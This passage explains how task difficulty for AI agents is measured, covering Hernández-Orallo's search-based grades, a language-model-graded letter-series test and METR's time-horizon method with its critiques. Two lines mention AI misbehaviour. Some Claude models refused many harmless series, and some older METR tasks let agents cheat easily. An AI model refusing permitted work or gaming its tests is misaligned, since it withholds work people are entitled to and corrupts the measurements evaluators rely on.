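Suppose a policy includes a sorting routine that takes 200 bits to write out. If the searcher already has this routine and can call it by an 8-bit name, the policy becomes 192 bits shorter and the search becomes 2^192 times as fast. Achille and Soatto prove the general rule that every bit saved halves the search time. A hint that contains 10 bits of relevant information makes the search 1,024 times as fast, which would reduce a 17-hour search to one minute. A complete plan removes the search and leaves only the time needed to carry it out. Repairs that a model memorised from its training data have the same effect on a bug-fixing test.

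The argument assumes that the agent can check its answers reliably and that past problems have something in common with the new one. Experience speeds up the search only by as many bits as it shares with the solution, so knowing Python, for example, does little to help someone guess a random password.

The same calculation can guide a real search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) divides the number of steps so far in each line of reasoning by the probability a language model gives to that sequence of steps, and continues the line with the lowest result first. If a solution has four steps and the model gives each a probability of one half, the result is 4 ÷ (1/16) = 64. With a probability of 0.9 for each step, it is about 6.

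Including prior knowledge makes the measure more realistic, but a task then no longer has a single difficulty score that applies to every agent. An evaluator can restore a common scale by choosing one body of knowledge as the reference, such as a standard library of routines or, as Achille and Soatto's theory allows, a language model. Scores on that scale then measure how hard a task is for an agent with only that knowledge.

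### Hard to find or slow to run

Search effort differs from computational complexity, which describes how the running time of an algorithm grows with the size of its input. A good algorithm that sorts n names by comparing them in pairs needs about n log n comparisons. That count covers only running the algorithm, so it is the same for someone who invented the algorithm and someone who copied it from a book. Hernández-Orallo's measure also includes the effort of finding the algorithm.

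According to *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), Levin's 1973 paper had two theorems. One concerned NP-completeness, which became a central idea in computational complexity. The other concerned universal search and attracted less attention, partly because Levin didn't suggest a proof.

Universal search can solve any checkable problem in at most about 2^L times the time taken by the best program for that problem, where L is the length of that program. Complexity theorists usually ignore the factor 2^L because it is a constant that doesn't grow with the input, and by that standard universal search is as good as any algorithm. But for a 1,000-bit program, the factor is a 302-digit number, and it accounts for nearly all of the difficulty in Hernández-Orallo's sense.

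Hutter's algorithm avoids multiplying the running time by this factor. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, then runs the best program it has found. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) also improves on Levin's search when a problem's solutions come with such proofs. But finding a proof can also take an enormous amount of time. That time may be negligible for someone who will use the program on ever larger inputs, but not for an agent that has to fix one bug by this afternoon.

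Both measures include running time, so a task can be difficult in Hernández-Orallo's sense even if its solution is obvious. A lock with 40 switches and one correct setting needs only the short policy "try every setting", but that policy may take 2^40 attempts, which adds about 40 bits to the difficulty. When an agent already has a good general method, only the running time varies from case to case. Someone who knows long division doesn't need to search for a method, so 1252/626 is harder for them than 6/3 only because it takes more steps.

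## Can one instance be graded before anyone has solved it?

Most people see at once that 13528/13528 is 1, but take longer to work out 1252/626. A program that uses long division on both may need more steps for 13528/13528. People find it easy because they use a shortcut, answering 1 whenever the two numbers are equal. Hernández-Orallo points out that a division method can include any number of such shortcuts, so the number of steps it takes measures only how hard an instance is for that method.

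The difficulty of comparing the panels of dots also depends on the policy. For a policy that counts the dots, all pairs are about equally easy, while a policy that checks random points can stop early if one panel is much darker than the other. An evaluator can't reliably identify easy instances by looking for a visible feature, such as the repeated number in 13528/13528, because 13528 to the power of 13528 has the same feature and is no easier than any other power of that size.

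### From crude policies to perfect ones

Hernández-Orallo therefore grades an instance relative to a task. The evaluator starts with the highest tolerance, which accepts any policy, and gradually lowers it to zero. At each level, the evaluator notes the acceptable policy that takes the least effort, where effort is the length of the policy plus the logarithm of its running time. This gives a list of policies that runs from crude to perfect. The difficulty of an instance is the effort of the cheapest policy on the list that handles it. In symbols, if π(t) is the cheapest acceptable policy for the task at tolerance t, then

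difficulty of instance i = the minimum of L(π(t)) + log₂ S(π(t)), over all t for which π(t) is acceptable on i.

Suppose a division task has the following list, with invented numbers.

| Policy | Questions it gets right | Effort | Best policy at tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 10% | 8 bits | 0.9 and above |
| Subtract repeatedly, up to nine times | 60% | 25 bits | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Long division | 100% | 40 bits | below 0.4 |

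The policy "answer 1" solves 13528/13528, so that question has a difficulty of 8 bits. 6/3 and 1252/626 each need two subtractions and have a difficulty of 25 bits, while 7674/6 needs long division and has a difficulty of 40 bits. The policy "answer 2" would solve 1252/626 with little effort, but it isn't on the list because "answer 1" takes less effort and gets more questions right.

The formula gives 6/3 and 1252/626 the same difficulty because it uses the policy's average running time over the whole task. This seems odd, and Hernández-Orallo also suggests a version that uses the policy's running time on the instance itself. Under that version, 1252/626 is slightly harder because subtracting longer numbers takes more steps.

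Exceptional instances get high grades even when their solutions are simple. Suppose one question in a million is 0/0, and the correct answer is "undefined". A policy needs a special rule to answer it, and no policy with that rule gets onto the list until the tolerance falls below one in a million. So 0/0 gets a slightly higher difficulty than long division. That is a reasonable measure of the effort needed to find a general method that covers 0/0, but not of how hard the question is for an agent that already knows the special rule.

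This definition assigns no difficulty to some instances. If a faulty answer key gives 2 for 6/3 in most trials and 3 in a few, the best policies will answer 2, and no policy on the list will handle the trials where the key gives 3.

The definition also works badly when there are only two possible answers. At a tolerance of 0.5, the policy that takes the least effort on the dot task may be "always pick the left panel". It succeeds on every pair in which the left panel is correct, so all those pairs get the lowest grade, even if the panels differ by a single dot. If "always pick the right panel" takes the same effort, both policies are on the list and every pair gets the lowest grade. Hernández-Orallo offers these formulas as a starting point.

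### Series graded by their programs

For most real tasks, nobody knows the best policy at even one tolerance. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado avoided this problem with the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. They generated the series with short programs for a very simple computer. Each program is the pattern a person has to find, so the designers have a solution before anyone attempts the series. They graded each series by the lowest value of L + log₂ S they could find among the programs that print it.

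A series is useful only if it has one reasonable continuation. Legg and Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the C-test requires one pattern to be clearly simpler than every other pattern that fits. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "a once, then each later letter twice" continues it with d. The two programs have similar lengths, so the C-test would reject this series. It would accept a, b, c, a, because every short program that prints those letters continues with b.

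These grades worked fairly well in early experiments with people. According to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), people's success correlated with the difficulty of the series and with their IQ test results, and very few solved series of difficulty 8 or more.

Ordinary IQ tests lack such grades, and a program with little general ability can do well on them. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) describes a small program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, which scored relatively well on many of these tests. It used ready-made rules for common kinds of series. It would solve aaaaaaa but probably not aacaeag, in which every second letter is an a and the others are a, c, e and g.

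### A language model as the reference machine

The C-test's computer has no knowledge of the world, so its program for the series "William I, William II, Henry I" would have to list every later name, although a person could describe the pattern as "the kings and queens of England". In a new test, C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo replaces the simple computer with a language model.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If a token has probability p, it costs −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The cost of a hint is the sum of the costs of its tokens, given the part of the series already shown. The difficulty of a series is the lowest value, among hints that enable the model to continue it correctly, of

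cost of the hint + log₂ (number of tokens the model uses).

One series combines Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, was given 13 terms, including only four tastes. Without a hint, it returned to "sweet" when the next taste should have been "umami". The hint "basic tastes" (30.8 bits) didn't help. With the hint "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits), the model continued the series correctly using 1,184 tokens. The difficulty is therefore 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 41.8 bits. If the model needs no hint, the difficulty is just the logarithm of the token count, which is about 8 bits for the easiest series.

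Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the series. For each one, it received a theme, the number of facts to recall and the number of operations to apply, and it returned a rule and the resulting terms. A series was valid if Gemini got the same terms when it followed the rule again in a separate session.

Gemini then wrote rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently, and a program added simple rivals such as repeating those terms. The shortest complete rule for the series of stars, tastes and days is 131.5 bits long. A rival is too close if it is at most 20.6 bits longer, which is the number of bits Qwen3-14B needs to add the shortest exception to a rule. After five terms, the rule that repeats them is 138.9 bits long, which is too close. After 13 terms, the shortest rival is 165.0 bits long, so the test shows 13 terms. For this comparison, Qwen3-14B calculates the lengths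 without seeing the series. Otherwise it could copy the terms using almost no bits, and "repeat these terms" would always be too close.

Gemini wrote 151 series, of which 107 were valid. Of the valid series, 71 had no close rival at some length, and Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of those 71 with a hint or without one. Hernández-Orallo calls these 51 certified.

### What twelve models could solve

Twelve language models then each made three attempts to continue each series by five terms. An attempt succeeded only if all five terms were right. The rank correlation between difficulty and average success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose.

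| Difficulty | Series | All twelve models | Six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Simpler measures did nearly as well on these 51 series. Leaving out the number of tokens gave a correlation of −0.78, and just counting the characters in Gemini's original rule gave −0.68. But counting characters did much worse on the 38 series that another reference model, Phi-4-reasoning, certified, giving −0.36 compared with −0.72 for the full measure.

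In one of the hardest series, each term is the colour of a snooker ball followed by a number. The colours follow a simple cycle. The fourth number is calculated by multiplying 4 by the value of the brown ball, also 4, and squaring the result, which gives 256. Its digits add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. Even numbers are halved at the end, but 71 is odd, so the term is "brown 71". Qwen3-14B could continue this series only when its hint was the entire rule, which gave a difficulty of 302.9 bits. All 36 attempts by the twelve models failed, although most got the colours right. Seven of the ten series above 190 bits have rules with at least five operations, so the series at the top of this scale mainly test whether a model can work backwards through long chains of operations.

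### Curves of success against difficulty

Grades like these let an evaluator plot an agent's success rate at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo calls this plot an agent response curve. Each point is the average result on instances of one difficulty, weighted by how often the task produces each one. If few instances have exactly the same difficulty, the evaluator can group them into ranges, as in the table above.

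For the new test, Hernández-Orallo fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each model's results. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its curve passes 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, has an ability of about 160 bits. The curves of four of the models fall like this:

| Model | Success falls to two thirds at | Success falls to one third at |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
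| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 88 bits | 131 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, covers ten of the twelve models. These ten models' abilities on the new test had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their scores on the index. Three Claude models complicate the comparison because they refused many of the series, and Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of the answers for Claude Fable 5.1.

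The hardest certified series has a difficulty of 380 bits, which is 190 bits above the point where GPT-5.6 Sol's curve falls to one third. So a reference model much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol can grade series that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly fails. But this range contains only ten series. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts on them and solved two of the ten in most of its attempts. With so few series, the proportion it would solve that often in a larger set could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

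The grades don't depend on the twelve models' results, so the curves could have been flat or rising. They fall, which is evidence that the grades measure something that makes series hard for these models. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as the reference, most models' success rates rose again among the series with the highest grades, and the best models never fell below 80 percent. Qwen3-8B had certified too few hard series to test them.

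If a task's difficulty is the length of its shortest acceptable policy, an agent's success curve for whole tasks must in theory reach zero. An agent that solves a task is itself an acceptable policy, so it can't solve a task whose difficulty exceeds the agent's own length. A curve for single instances need not reach zero, because an agent may have memorised the answer to a very hard instance, and someone who guesses between two panels will be right half the time at every difficulty.

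### Grades that are too high or too low

The calculated difficulty is an upper limit, because nobody can try every hint. One series takes the names of the months, reverses them, keeps three letters and adds a number. Its grade comes from the hint "Month names reversed", which takes 39.5 bits. "Months spelled backwards" takes 37.2 bits and would probably have worked too, but the search didn't try it. Errors are larger when Qwen3-14B needs a hint that spells out a list other models have learned. Two series graded at about 240 bits had such hints, and the six strongest models solved these series in 61 and 78 percent of attempts. A longer search later lowered both grades.

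The grades also don't measure how much computation a model needs. In Levin's search, a difficulty of 100 bits means about 2^100 steps. Yet the six strongest models solved 65 percent of the series graded between 100 and 150 bits, using at most 16,000 tokens per attempt. One reason may be that a stronger model gives the right pattern a higher probability than Qwen3-14B does. Another is that many wordings describe the same pattern, while the grade counts only the wording found with the fewest bits. A series graded 10 bits higher is therefore probably harder, but it doesn't necessarily take a stronger model 1,024 times as much computation.

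A grade may also seem too low for how hard a series is to solve. A rule based on a hash is short, but its terms look random. In this test, such series fail certification because the reference model can't calculate hashes without running a program. If it could run programs, it might certify them, and they would then get low grades even though every model might fail to solve them. Hernández-Orallo argues against removing such series just because nobody can solve them, since a stronger model may eventually find the pattern.

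Finally, the check for rivals missed a simpler pattern in three of the 51 certified series. One of them uses only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five numbers shown were all below 10, so they fit the ordinary Fibonacci numbers equally well. Models that continued with the ordinary numbers were marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Without these three series, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens from −0.79 to −0.84.

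### Choosing the reference model

The grade of a single series can depend heavily on the reference model. The series of reversed months has a difficulty of 50.3 bits with Qwen3-14B, but 113.5 with Qwen3-8B and 127.7 with Phi-4-reasoning, because those two models needed the whole rule as a hint. The rankings of the twelve models change much less. Rankings from any two reference models have a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99.

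The abilities measured with different reference models are also roughly proportional. Those measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, much as a length in feet is a fixed multiple of the same length in metres. Hernández-Orallo takes this as a sign of a ratio scale, on which one ability can be twice another. The evidence is limited, since it comes from twelve models, two of which have abilities near zero.

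A reference model shouldn't be tested on the series it certified, because it can continue every one of them with a suitable hint. When Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning attempted the 28 series they had both certified, each model's own grades predicted its results better than the other model's grades did. The two sets of grades predicted the results of the twelve other models about equally well.

### From series to interactive tasks

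A person continuing a series doesn't affect what comes next. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports this as a criticism of the original C-test, and it also applies to the new one. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. In a series, the rule that produces the terms is also the solution, but a game can have short rules and still be hard to play well. The evaluator would therefore have to grade the least demanding policy that plays the game well, given what the agent can observe.

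In principle, an evaluator could grade the kernS bug in the same way, by looking for the smallest hint that lets a reference model repair it. The hint might be the name of the variable that has no value. However, the reference model would still have to carry out the repair. Qwen3-14B failed to continue 20 of the 71 series that had no close rival, even when given the full rule for some of them, and repairing a large project takes many more steps than continuing a series. Grading hard repairs would probably require a much stronger reference model, and its developers would have to let the evaluator see its token probabilities.

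## Is the time a person needs a good measure of difficulty for an agent?

Timing a programmer is simpler than grading a bug by hints, and it works for tasks that no model can do yet. A task's human completion time is how long a suitably skilled person takes to finish it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has used these times to build the best-known difficulty scale for agents. METR gives each agent a time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50 percent. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so its horizon isn't the length of time it can work alone.

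### Timing people

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single questions, such as which of four files is a shell script, and take a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by running it on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

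Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience did most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. METR's own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, with a timer that stopped as soon as they chose an answer.

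When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, estimates that ordinary averages would make the recorded times about 25 percent longer.

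METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. People succeeded in only 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six. METR records two hours, although most of the people who tried needed longer.

For 21 tasks, METR had no successful attempt under proper test conditions, so its researchers estimated the time from how long similar tasks had taken and how long people had needed when checking that the task worked. A few machine-learning research tasks have no natural end because the result can always be improved. METR gave people about eight hours for each and recorded eight hours as its length. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine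 hours.

### From times to a horizon

In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every trial as a success or a failure. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

predicted success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human completion time and h is the agent's horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and predicted success is one half. The slope β sets how quickly predicted success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. Similar tasks tend to have similar results, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

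Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so β × log₂(h/t) is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and predicted success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) = 77 percent. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
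| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Each doubling of the time a person needs multiplies the agent's odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings, so the 80 percent horizon is 120 / 2^2.31, or about 24 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 study, had a similar gap, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and about 15 minutes at 80 percent.

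The same formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about 36 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. METR says in its note that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99 percent.

The 80 percent horizon also has a weakness. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change in results on long tasks can also shift the curve for short ones. Suppose the agent in the example has been tested only on 30-minute and 8-hour tasks. Its success rate on the long tasks rises from 23 to 40 percent, while its success rate on the short ones stays at 77 percent. The 50 percent horizon doubles to about four hours, but the 80 percent horizon falls from 24 to 22 minutes, even though the agent does no worse on tasks of either length.

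A 50 percent success rate could also mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never the other half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports something in between for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an evaluator who knows only that a task takes a person two hours can't reliably predict whether GPT-5 can do it.

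Task length is a better guide to averages. Across the 2025 suite, the correlation between the logarithm of human time and the models' success was −0.91. The average correlation between pairs of models' success rates was only 0.73.

### Longer tasks and wider margins

Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons had doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025. As agents improved, the suite ran short of tasks they couldn't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and agents could easily cheat on others.

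| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Changing the tasks lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so progress since 2023 looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall but concedes that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

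The added long tasks also narrowed the margins of error. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But the margin was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

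Adding long tasks is expensive because timing one person on a 30-hour task means paying a professional for at least 30 hours, and that person may fail. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people and, to save money, had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins of error.

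In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The time a person needs becomes less useful as a measure once agents do better than the people who were timed. An evaluator can still estimate how long a harder task would take a person, or infer its length from which agents solve it, but neither method involves timing a person doing the task.

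### What if the human times are wrong?

Some errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons. Suppose METR's testers were unusually fast, and an ordinary professional would take twice as long on every task. Three successive agents with measured horizons of one, two and four hours should then have horizons of two, four and eight hours. Each agent's horizon would still be twice the previous agent's, so the doubling time would stay the same.

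ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter by varying those times and recalculating the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. If the times for all tasks were wrong in the same direction, by as much as the typical spread between people, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could be as short as 52 minutes or as long as 4.6 hours.

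The same check treated each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it. This raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so a two-hour horizon became about two and a half to three hours. In its January note, METR had predicted an increase. But if METR's reason for leaving out failures is right, part of this increase is spurious, because someone who gives up after a problem with their computer hasn't shown that the task is long.

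The trend would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. Suppose METR timed stronger professionals on the long tasks, so that what it calls a four-hour task would take an ordinary professional eight hours, while its one-hour tasks are correct. An improvement from one hour to four (two doublings) would really be an improvement from one hour to eight (three doublings), so progress would be 1.5 times as fast as it looked. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

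Guessing how long tasks take a person could cause a similar error in either direction. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. METR says it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates for these tasks are consistently too high or too low. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 have measured times, which is too few to tell whether the estimates are off in this way.

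Even errors in task times that cancel out on average can distort a horizon. They put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80 percent horizon. For an agent that succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve also tends to raise the 50 percent horizon, because the curve reaches 50 percent only near the longest tasks or beyond them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent. According to the paper, these estimates are very uncertain, and the reduction in the 50 percent horizon could be 60 percent or zero.

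### Ten times longer, but hardly harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They let difficulty rise quickly over some ranges of human time and slowly over others, but did not let it fall.

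Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a person needs. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's usual chart, which gives equal space to equal ratios, the two improvements look the same.

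To check that the more flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups at a time and used it to predict results on the fifth. The flexible curve did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

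The best current models have time horizons well past 30 minutes, so this flat stretch mainly affects comparisons with models from 2023 and 2024. There may be other flat stretches, though. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty is not guaranteed to rise steadily with time for tasks longer than those now available. If difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 100 hours, for example, horizons could triple without much improvement in the agents.

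Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't have to be converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons, and they match them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's horizons may therefore measure the models' capability well, even where they poorly estimate the length of task a model can do.

Tasks that take a person the same amount of time also differ greatly in difficulty for agents. If the chance of success in each trial depended only on this time, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated trials should have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent were. Something else about the tasks must be deciding many of the results.

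*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that this variation makes METR's 80 percent horizons about ten times too long. Suppose an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 50 percent of the time on the other half. Its average is 74.5 percent, but it would succeed 91 percent of the time on a task midway in difficulty between the two kinds, measured by the logarithm of the odds. A horizon based on tasks of middling difficulty would therefore overstate how well the agent does on one-hour tasks as a whole. This effect probably doesn't make METR's figures wrong by so much, because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, and the hard ones already pull it down.

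### Quick for people, hard for agents

In other fields, human time can be a much worse guide. When METR applied its method to mathematics, it found horizons similar to those for software. For computer tasks that require looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what they saw. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

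How hard a task is for people can help predict how hard it is for agents and still mislead an evaluator. Suppose that 80 percent of the computer tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents, and that 50 percent of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for agents. The odds that a task is hard for agents are four times as high for tasks that people find hard as for tasks that people find easy. But an evaluator who expected agents to find a task easy whenever people do would be wrong on half of those tasks.

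On some tasks, the time a person needs seems to predict an agent's success weakly or not at all. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, a model's success didn't correlate with the price of the job. Price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer would need, and Kwa's note doesn't explain the result. METR also found only a weak relationship between human time and success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

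METR replies that it claims its time horizons apply only to the kinds of tasks in its suite. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, but has found similar exponential growth in other fields. This is a reasonable defence of the trend. It also means that tasks that take a person an hour can vary in difficulty for an agent, and that a horizon is of little use unless its field is stated.

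### Tidy tasks and tedious ones

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions, a program checks the result, and the agent doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that tend to make real work messier, such as limited resources or an unfamiliar situation, and counted how many each of the longer tasks had. The average was 3.2, and no task had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

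Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of mess lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If this continued, going from 3 kinds of mess to 9 would lower it by nearly 50 points, but the suite has no tasks messy enough to check. METR mainly replies that agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points in both groups. So mess may shorten horizons without slowing their growth, at least within the range METR tested.

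Automatic checking misses another part of the difficulty. A programmer's repair has to be good enough for colleagues to accept, as well as pass tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' repairs that had passed the tests. Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade, and METR concedes that this makes it hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well agents do in real work.

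Measuring difficulty by human time can also make tedious tasks look hard. Someone might need three days to copy figures from a thousand receipts into a spreadsheet, but no single receipt is hard. METR tries to exclude such tasks by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. By this rule, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried.

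This rule accounts for work that many people could share, but not for slow steps that must be done in sequence. If a programmer has to wait 20 minutes for a program to compile before each of six attempts at a repair, the waiting adds two hours to the recorded time but gives an agent nothing more to work out. The recorded time also can't show whether agents fail long tasks more often because the tasks are hard throughout or only because they offer more chances to make a mistake.

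### Whose time?

A person who knows a project can be far quicker than an equally skilled newcomer. Kwa and colleagues timed METR staff and outside contractors on a small set of real problems from software that the staff maintain. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A problem that took a maintainer 10 minutes might therefore take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours.

The agents did worse on these problems than their horizons predicted from the maintainers' times, but about as well as predicted from the contractors' times. This makes sense because agents, like the contractors, usually start without knowing the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. A company that wants to give its experienced engineers' work to an agent should therefore not compare the agent's horizon with the hours those engineers spend.

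The testers' general skill also affects the recorded times. METR notes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. Using them as testers would shorten the recorded times, and therefore the agents' time horizons, even if the agents performed the same. METR considers its choice of testers reasonable and thinks keeping it consistent is more important. Consistency is enough for following a trend, but someone who wants to know whether an agent can replace a particular employee needs times from people like that employee.

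*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

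Some of this large gap could come from whose time is used to measure difficulty. If the companies' figures reflect the hours of engineers who know their projects well, METR's comparison suggests that familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Messier work and extrapolation errors could account for the rest. Timing newcomers and the companies' engineers on the same tasks would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the project.

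## How do records of success and failure become a difficulty scale?

An evaluator who has run many agents on the same tasks can estimate difficulty without timing anyone. Tasks that most agents fail are probably hard, but a task's failure rate also depends on which agents tried it. Item response models, which come from educational testing, account for this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

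### Ability minus difficulty

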